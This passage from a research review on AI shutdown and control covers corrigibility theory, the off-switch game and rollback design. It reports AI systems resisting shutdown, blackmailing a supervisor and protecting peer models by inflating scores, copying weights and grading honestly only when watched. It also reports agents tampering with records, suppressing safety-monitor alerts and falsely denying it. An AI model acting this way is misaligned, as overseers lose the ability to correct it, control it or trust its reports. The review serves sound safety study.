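This is more than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18%. The agent should also obey an order to stop when e is below this threshold. If e is 10%, a stop order raises the probability that the batch is wrong from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected value of carrying on falls to −5, and the agent should obey. If e is exactly 2/11, the probability rises only to one third, and carrying on is worth 0, the same as stopping. An agent that believes e is higher than 2/11 would ignore the order, even though it is still trying to serve her interests.

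Greater confidence, like a less reliable overseer, makes the agent less willing to defer. If the agent's probability that the batch is correct rises from 0.9 to 0.99, it defers only while e is below about 2%, and at 0.999 the limit is about 0.2%. When it is certain that U is +10, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10(1 − e), so it bypasses the overseer whenever e is above zero. If the overseer is perfect, the agent is indifferent between acting and deferring. An agent that becomes surer of its overseer's wishes as it learns will therefore tolerate fewer of her mistakes.

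Avoiding being stopped isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent reasons in the same way as the car, and an overseer cannot easily tell them apart. Designers can't solve this simply by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because in simulations the agent was most valuable to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The more actions it had to choose from, the more value it lost when designers strengthened its incentive to defer.

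*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the agent estimate the human's utilities from what she communicates. It proves that the agent never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but that if her rationality is limited, the agent leaves the switch alone only under uncertainty.

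The proposal's main weakness is that it assumes an agent that already aims to maximise the overseer's payoff. If training has instead produced an agent that values completed refunds, the agent is certain that another batch is good by its own standard, so it has nothing it needs to learn from the engineer's decision. The game also makes the overseer's decision the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

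### Corrigibility and utility indifference

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a broader aim they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or cause them. Thorstad lists their four conditions. The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes, so if it builds a successor, they can stop that too.

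An agent could tolerate shutdown and still fail the other conditions. The shop's agent might stop when the engineer presses the key but never tell her that the key no longer reaches the run that writes the letters. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, includes this distinction in its formal definition of the shutdown problem, with one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the system and all its subagents have actually shut down. An agent solves the problem only if the expected outcome for the human is no worse than zero. Obedience alone does not guarantee this, because the agent's subagents may carry on after it stops.

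A simple attempt to build a corrigible agent would give it two utility functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down once someone presses the button. But if the agent expects to score more under one than under the other, it has a reason to influence the button. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, adds a compensating payment when someone presses it. For an action a, the payment is

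f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

If the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues found that such agents still fail in several ways, which follow from the formula. With the compensating term included, the expected score of action a is E[U_N | not pressed, a]. The agent therefore plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It won't spend any time saving its work in a form the engineer could recover after a stop. It places no value on a working button, so it would dismantle the button if the parts were slightly useful, and it might create a subagent without one.

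The formula can even reward the agent for causing a press. Suppose a batch of refunds is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, for an average of 5. The agent could set up an alarm that prompts the engineer to press the button whenever the batch is worth 0. Whenever she doesn't press the button, the batch is then worth 10, so the agent's expected score doubles even though the refunds are no better. Researchers call this "managing the news".

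### Interruptions during training

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without understanding its overseers, because interruptions reduce its reward. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 10 for fetching a crate from the yard and 6 for sorting crates indoors. For safety, a guard sends it back from the yard half the time, so its trips there earn 5 on average. A robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, even though its owners didn't want that.

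In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called a learning algorithm safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the policy it eventually learns. Whether an algorithm qualifies depends on how it estimates the value of an action. For example, a guard might send a robot back from a yard. Q-learning, an off-policy method, adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action available next, even if the robot did something else, so it still values the yard by what the robot could have done there. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the action the robot actually took, including the forced return, so it gives the yard a lower value. Orseau and Armstrong proved that off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn the best policy as though nobody had interfered, provided interruptions are limited in how often they occur. Sarsa needs a modification to do the same.

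Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses the model's own recent attempts, which makes it closer to Sarsa, so the guarantee does not carry over automatically. The guarantee also does not cover planning, and an agent that reads in its instructions that an interruption is coming can still work around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two lines of work as complementary. They study when the best policy allows a shutdown, while Orseau and Armstrong study when shutdowns do not interfere with learning the best policy.

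### Thornley's theorems

Thornley sets aside the wider demands of corrigibility and focuses on the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems to show why this is difficult. They apply to more agents than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues, which concerned agents that maximise expected utility.

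His First Theorem shows when an agent's preferences will lead it to interfere with the button. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The agent will reliably lower the chance if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and raise it if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button. The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers. Its preferences must be transitive, must not depend on what other options are available, and must not change when probability shifts between outcomes it is indifferent between. It must also have no aversion to the act of interfering with the button itself.

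An agent might avoid this result by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack one. The proof also assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Imagine an agent that discovers facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when runs are equally long. It can find between zero and five facts in each run, which gives 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

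An agent may interfere with the shutdown button even when doing so takes time and effort. A useful agent has to be patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less now to get more later. In his Third Theorem, Thornley proves that even a minimally patient agent will in some cases give up part of its goal early on to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more.

Thorstad objects that the theorems don't account for the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also see interfering with the shutdown button as bad in itself, which contradicts one of the First Theorem's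 assumptions.

Thornley anticipated part of this reply. He doubts that engineers could be confident they had trained in a strong and general enough aversion to interference, because "interference" is a complicated concept and nobody can yet predict AI systems' behaviour well. Thorstad answers that obeying imperfectly is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may be true, but his argument is about existential catastrophe. A shutdown mechanism for a billing agent fails if the agent ignores an ordinary request to stop, or keeps the engineer from learning anything that would lead her to make one.

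### Agents that do not mind how long they run

Thornley used the theorems to look for a solution, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions. He proposes giving up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £100 to the salary, while someone with a gap between a career in law and a career in music may still have no preference if one of them pays £100 more.

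Thornley wants agents to have such gaps between runs of different lengths and ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four if both runs were the same length, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. It could then work well in a run of any length without having a reason to lengthen or shorten it.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in a 2026 paper that Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins on small grids and could step on a button to delay shutdown and extend the game. The training reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same game length, which pushed it to vary the length. The researchers measured neutrality as −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the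 time scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer game scores 0. They measured usefulness as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available within the length it chose. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness while collecting less than it could. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects ten. A neutral agent, which gets a perfect score, chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. The loss grows without limit as the long game's reward increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. How much this matters in practice depends on how often an agent controls how long it runs. The shop's engineer would not want an agent that abandons half its jobs midway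 because it has no preference for finishing them. She could avoid some of the loss by fixing the length of the run herself, but she would have to know in advance how long the work will take.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies incomplete preferences in a game related to the off-switch game. The agent can block its own shutdown, cause it or defer to the human. The paper requires that the agent always have a better option than blocking when the human wants a shutdown, and a better option than causing one when she doesn't. It concludes that AI safety requires uncertainty, incomplete preferences and utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

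### Agents that seek shutdown

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson reverse the instrumental argument by proposing agents whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Self-preservation would not serve that goal, and an agent that got out of control should use its new freedom to switch itself off. They think this would also provide a tripwire, because a shutdown that nobody ordered would be a sign to overseers that the agent had acquired dangerous capabilities.

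An agent that seeks shutdown is easy to specify in theory. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except an inescapable "death" state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent goes there as fast as it can. According to the paper, such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of doing its work. Its designers would have to keep the shutdown switch out of its reach and offer shutdown as a reward for finishing a task.

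An agent that cannot reach the switch may still influence the person who can. By Thornley's First Theorem, it will reliably try to get the button pressed. If the shop's engineer stops the agent only when something goes wrong, the agent may get shut down sooner by doubling every refund than by finishing the job. Soares and colleagues raised the problem of manipulation in 2015, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome it. That depends largely on whether honest work remains the easiest way for the agent to reach its goal, and a more capable agent will have more ways to alarm its overseers.

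## Whether current AI agents behave strategically towards their overseers

An agent that avoids being stopped may be strategic only towards its task, and work around the stop as it would any other obstacle. Few experiments separately vary the task and how the agent expects its overseers to respond, which is usually necessary to distinguish this behaviour from strategic behaviour towards overseers.

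### The Palisade experiments

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known tests, which the nonprofit Palisade Research ran on thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. In each trial, the model worked in a sandbox on a short series of easy maths problems, fetching each one with a typed command. Partway through, it received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the series unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

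How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the prompt. In Thorstad's summary of the results, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about shutdown. He finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in only 2% of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when it was told to stop even if this interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

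Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before anything the user writes. This finding is awkward for operators, since the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent rule about stopping.

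News reports and safety advocates tend to quote the study's finding that some models resisted up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. That figure is the maximum across all combinations of model and prompt that included such an instruction, so it describes one model under one prompt. Its 95% confidence interval of 96% to 98% is about as wide as 1,000 runs of a single combination would give, and reflects only how precisely the researchers measured that combination. In the same study, GPT-5 had a resistance rate of zero when the instruction was in the user's message. Thorstad goes further and argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

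### Survival, the task or the wording

A model might resist shutdown because it values staying on, because it is trying to finish its maths task, or because it cannot tell which of two conflicting instructions matters more to the user. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out which. The team rebuilt Palisade's test environment and ran the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything other than immediately letting the shutdown proceed as a failure, even a brief look through the files.

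| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Prompt does not mention shutdown | 7% |
| User's message warns of a shutdown and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
| Message adds that this takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Message also says that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original wording, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

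OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs.

A model that valued staying on for its own sake should also resist after finishing the maths, and should resist harder when it is about to be wiped, but neither happened. The second result is weak evidence, because a model that recognises the set-up as a test has no reason to believe the threat. But Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it didn't value staying on for its own sake. Whenever it had received the warning and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress.

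Task completion and ambiguous wording are harder to tell apart, since both predict that resistance will end once no task remains and fall when the prompt ranks shutdown above the task. A commenter under the post argued that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them, but give more weight to an explicit order. If so, the same reasoning could produce other unwanted behaviour wherever nobody has thought to forbid it. One of the researchers replied that obedience and a wish to finish this particular task explain all the observations, and that a general tendency towards self-preservation is possible but not needed to explain them.

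Ambiguous instructions do not easily explain Grok 4's behavior. When clearly told to stop even at the task's expense, it disobeyed in two out of three trials. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so its clean result does not cover the model that resisted most under instruction. Palisade's own follow-up also found that clearer prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own wording, which also told the model to keep requesting problems. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

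A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, repeated part of the work with o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's report. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so the two results agree only roughly. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, resistance fell to zero. The write-up suggests keeping the clear instruction and increasing the pressure to finish the task, which would best separate the two remaining explanations. If resistance came back, ambiguity could not be the whole cause.

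These results show models acting strategically towards the task. The stop was coming regardless of what the model did, and the trials did not require it to consider how a person would react to its interference.

Google DeepMind classes the resistance as an accident risk rather than evidence that a model is pursuing its own agenda. Operators have reason to care either way. Suppose the engineer at the online shop tells her agent to refund every customer by midnight and, elsewhere, to stop when asked. Her instructions conflict in the way Palisade's did by design, and she is unlikely to test her wording a thousand times before using it. Even if the agent stopped in all 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 30 failures a day if it received 10,000 stop requests daily. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because better wording can correct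 a misunderstanding but does little about an agent that understands the order and has decided to evade it.

### Models that protect other models

Blackmail is a better candidate for strategy towards an overseer, since it requires predicting how the victim will respond. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that such results stemmed largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without such language, which companies' real prompts almost never contain, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing.

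*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, put a model to work at a fictional company, either grading another model or managing the files that held the other model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers told the tested model about its past dealings with this "peer" but say they never asked it to protect anyone.

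All eight models tested acted to protect a peer from shutdown to some degree. They inflated the peer's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, disabled the shutdown process or moved the peer's weights somewhere safe. Kahn reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are peak rates, and the behaviour was much weaker towards peers a model had a bad history with. A peer's presence also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and in 1% without one.

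The strongest evidence of strategic behaviour is that some models graded honestly when they thought people were monitoring them and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. By the counterfactual test, these models were strategic towards their overseers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted openly. It refused the work, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal, so the overseer could at least see that it was not complying.

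The motive is much less clear, and Song says her team does not know it. The paper's possible explanations include role-play, patterns from the training text, a concept of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real preference for preservation. It would help to run a comparison, which the team had not yet done, where the same honest grading would lead to a human employee losing a job. A model that protected the employee just as often would have a general reluctance to harm its colleagues, with no particular loyalty to AI. The fictional company is also a reason for caution, though Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied weights when the researchers ran the scenario in ordinary commercial harnesses. Even role-play would be a problem for a company that uses one agent to supervise another, because the supervisor's reports would be wrong.

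### Motives in the 2026 incidents

Nobody designed the summer's incidents to test whether agents resist oversight, so no researcher had deliberately tempted the agents to do so. However, the incidents occurred during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, and most evidence about the agents' motives comes from what they wrote as they worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they looked for another way to pass. Of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour, 97 said they wanted access to the program that scored them or information about it. Most also said they hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other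 agents. OpenAI calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. That describes the methods fairly, but nearly all of the agents were still trying to get a passing score.

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded somewhere, in small tests. Wherever Wijk and colleagues saw agents explain the tampering, its target was an automated scorer, not a human reader. The agents had worked out the answers by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them. But OpenAI used no scorer of that kind, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. A false expectation of being examined was therefore enough to lead them to tamper.

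A scorer that only awards marks cannot intervene, so it is part of the task rather than an overseer. The tampering was therefore strategic towards the task, though it could still mislead a person who later relied on the same records. The agents also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's own. Those checks can block an agent, so they count as overseers. The agents were strategic towards them but short-sighted, dealing with a check when it blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and that reasoning was weak. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none did.

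The finding about people is less certain than the one about the scorer. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. An agent might also take people into account in its plans without writing this down.

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises they had been told were simulations. It found that the models recklessly continued the task even where this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased towards readings of the evidence that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no concealment and no attempt to evade oversight, so by its account the models acted strategically in pursuing the task but not towards their overseers.

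In one of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, Claude Mythos 5 answered somewhat strategically towards its overseers, even if the attack in the worst incident was not strategic. Researchers cut off the record of that incident at various points and asked the model whether it might be harming real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans, though the company does not consider the effect large.

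An agent can fail to follow an instruction to stop because it is reckless, even if it isn't plotting against its overseers. When the researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope immediately before its next move, it stopped its behaviour 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that move, it stopped only 40% of the time. Plotting isn't needed to explain this drop, since the reminder may have had less effect as the work went on. Biased reasoning can also cause a monitor to fail without any plotting by the model. One of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which reads the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

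### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering at the company weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the cases to 3 and 6 October. Unlike the break-ins, these cases affected human safety staff, and nobody had asked the agents to attack anything.

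*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fuller account. A researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but its findings no longer reached a human, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

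The other agent, running GPT-6 Astra, had to make one program match a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it handed the work to a subagent, it softened this instruction to a requirement to monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. The parent agent reported the job as done without mentioning the removal. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

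OpenAI has not decided between two explanations, which The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) summarises as overzealous instruction-following and a tendency to evade monitoring. The first is plausible because both agents had an instruction that, taken to an extreme, covered the monitor, and OpenAI had already seen persistence cause trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model that had failed in ways its earlier tests had not captured. But both agents had a warning in front of them and had considered keeping the safeguard before arguing themselves out of it, which an agent that merely missed the monitor's importance would not usually do.

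The false denial is the most suspicious detail, because it kept the overseer from correcting the change. But agents also misreport their work by mistake, and a single denial cannot show whether this agent would have told the truth to a user it expected to approve. Both cases should be classified as undetermined. Earlier tests of Astra do not settle the question either. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their chains of thought, but mostly when testers had instructed them to, so the result does not show that they are inclined to do so. OpenAI's alignment tests found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

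OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents from the same points and examine the models' internal activity. A useful pair would give an agent the same instruction in both versions, but the obstacle would be a safety monitor in one and equally inconvenient ordinary software in the other. If the agent removed both equally often, it would probably be over-applying its instructions, while removing the monitor more often would be evidence of evasion. OpenAI has already updated an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. Acting before the question is settled seems right, since the alerts failed to arrive whatever the agent's reason. Zorz adds that no automatic system stopped either run, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched new work with monitoring turned off.

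### When the agent suspects a test

Paired evaluations work only if the agent treats them as real, and evaluation awareness makes that doubtful. An agent that suspects it is being tested might not change its behavior, but the evaluator can no longer assume that it will behave the same way in ordinary use.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects one, and b its rate when it does not. The evaluator observes

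s·a + (1 − s)·b.

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in half of the rest. The evaluator then sees misbehaviour in 0.04 × 0.5 = 2% of runs. If the model rarely suspected a test in deployment, it would misbehave in close to 50% of runs there. The evaluator could not use the overall rate alone to distinguish this model from one that misbehaves 2% of the time whether or not it suspects a test.

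The evaluator could look only at the runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. Out of 1,000 runs that leaves about 40, and even if all 40 were clean, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Those 40 would also not be a random sample, because they would come disproportionately from the scenarios that look least like tests. And a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

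Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the shutdown experiments, Google DeepMind found that Gemini considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% in the version with an advance warning. A model that treats getting past the notice as the point of the exercise may interfere with it because it expects the tester to want this. Google DeepMind does not report how often Gemini considered this possibility in runs where it complied, so the figures do not prove that suspicion caused the interference. Still, the suspicion makes the trials poor evidence of how Gemini would respond to a shutdown it took to be real.

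Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might hold back in a real network, but Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was attacking real systems.

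Some of Anthropic's methods depend less on staging a convincing test. Its researchers took the record of a real incident, changed one piece of evidence and reran the model from that point. When they added a line clearly stating that a target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its malicious software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This method only works if there is an incident to start from. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI systems into auditing before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident. As models get better at recognising an audit, overseers will have to rely more on monitoring, because an investigation begins only after the agent has acted.

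## Pausing, halting and rolling back

When monitoring detects a problem, the overseer can pause the agent, halt it or perform a rollback. Pausing suspends the agent but keeps its state so that it can resume. Halting ends its operation, including its copies and delegated tasks, with no automatic restart. A rollback returns a model, an agent's state or the systems the agent changed to an earlier condition. Unlike pausing and halting, which affect only what the agent does next, a rollback deals with what it has already done. The rollback usually has to wait until the agent has stopped, because an agent that is still running can interfere with the repair.

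Four other measures are easy to confuse with pausing, halting and rolling back. Throttling slows an agent down, for example by letting it make ten payments a minute instead of a thousand. Disabling a capability takes away one tool and leaves the rest. Revoking access cancels the agent's credentials. Deleting the weights destroys the file needed to load the model again, but copies already in the chips' memory keep running until someone stops them.

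| Measure | State kept | What continues to run | Who can resume or reverse it | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Record, memory, credentials and place in the task | Jobs that outside systems have already accepted | The overseer | No new requests from any run, and a resumed job that repeats nothing |
| Halt | Logs and records, as evidence | Jobs that outside systems have already accepted | Nobody automatically; a person must start a new job | No live process, credential or scheduled restart |
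| Rollback | The earlier condition and a log of later changes | Anything the overseer has not stopped | Whoever holds the later version | A match with the earlier condition, with other people's later work intact |
| Throttling | Everything | The whole agent, more slowly | Whoever set the limit | The rate in the tool's own logs |
| Disabling a capability | Everything | Every other tool | Whoever controls the harness | Failed calls to that tool |
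| Revoking access | The agent's own state | Inference, and tools with other valid keys | The issuer of the key | A refused test request |
| Deleting weights | Records, but no model to read them | Loaded copies, and copies stored elsewhere | Nobody, unless a copy survives | Proof that no copy survives, which is hard to get |

Evidence that an agent has paused should come from outside the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, found an agent trying to delete her emails although she had told it to ask first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that it ignored repeated commands to stop, and that she had to terminate it on the computer that hosted it. Yue said the agent lost her instruction when its harness shortened ("compacted") the record to make room. A typed "stop" is only more text for the model to continue, so it doesn't count as a pause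 even if the agent obeys.

### Three kinds of rollback

A developer can return to an earlier model version by serving older weights. This helps if an update introduced the fault, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. It may not change the agent's plan either, because the older model will read the same record, including its mistakes, and continue from there.

An operator can also restore the agent from a checkpoint, a stored copy of its record, memory and place in the task. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back, from its changes to the world, which an operator can reverse only in part. Restoring one without the other can cause errors. For example, an agent restored to a point before it sent a payment has no record of the payment and may send it again.

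The third kind of rollback undoes the agent's effects on the world, and how fully it can do so depends on the action. Deleting a file exactly reverses its creation, but cancelling a ticket for a fee only compensates for the booking. Zhai and colleagues hold that a settled payment has no remedy, or none at an acceptable price.

These distinctions are much older than AI agents. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described how databases group changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. The database keeps a log of changes, so it can rebuild its current state from an old copy and the log. Gray called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as a cash dispenser paying out notes. Once a transaction is complete, it can only be corrected by another, which he called a compensating transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone pays the difference.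 Bookkeepers had long followed the same rule, correcting errors by adding new entries and never altering old ones.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, extended this to long jobs. They split a job into short transactions and guarantee that either all of them complete or compensating transactions amend whatever was completed. Some agent systems now copy this design. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for its compensating calls. The model may make them up, which could cause a second error, such as a refund to an invented account number. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism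 in only 27 of 435 works.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must not need anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A payment cannot be exactly reversed because the money is now in someone else's account, and the payer has to ask for it back or go to court. Nor can a sent message, because deleting it doesn't remove what a reader has learned. The same is true of a leaked secret, although its owner can sometimes make it worthless, for example by replacing a leaked password, which isn't possible with a leaked list of salaries.

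A catalogue by two researchers covers 536 tools that agents use. Of these, 203 change something, and the catalogue provisionally classes 115 of those as irreversible. The labels are rough. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the catalogue, and nearly all the others were more pessimistic.

Rolling back also gets harder with time, because other people build on what the agent did. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a later writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later change in every trial. Merging the three versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits touched the same line, a person had to decide how to resolve them. Pausing early is therefore valuable even when the overseer isn't sure that anything is wrong, because it keeps the agent from making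 more changes that she may have to undo.

An operator should not rely on the agent to tell her what can be undone. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

### A payroll run stopped at payment 400

A company's payroll agent has to pay 1,000 employees £2,000 each. It instructs the bank one payment at a time, and the harness records each confirmation. It has delegated two tasks to other runs, one emailing the payslips and the other preparing a tax return from the month's total. After 400 payments, worth £800,000, a payroll clerk suspects the agent is using last year's pay rates and stops it. Both delegated tasks are still running.

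If she pauses the job but the pause stops only the parent run, all 1,000 employees will still get payslips, including the 600 who have not been paid, and the tax return will report £2 million in wages. A pause that covers all three runs stops the job before payment 401. It keeps the job's place and leaves its credentials valid, so she can resume it after correcting the rates. But the saved state goes out of date. If she pays five urgent cases by hand during the pause, the agent will pay them again when it resumes unless it checks with the bank first.

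A paused step must also resume only once. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause and resume functions of five widely used agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build harnesses. When several processes resumed the same paused step at the same moment, the pending action usually ran once for each process, so a single approval could release the same payment several times.

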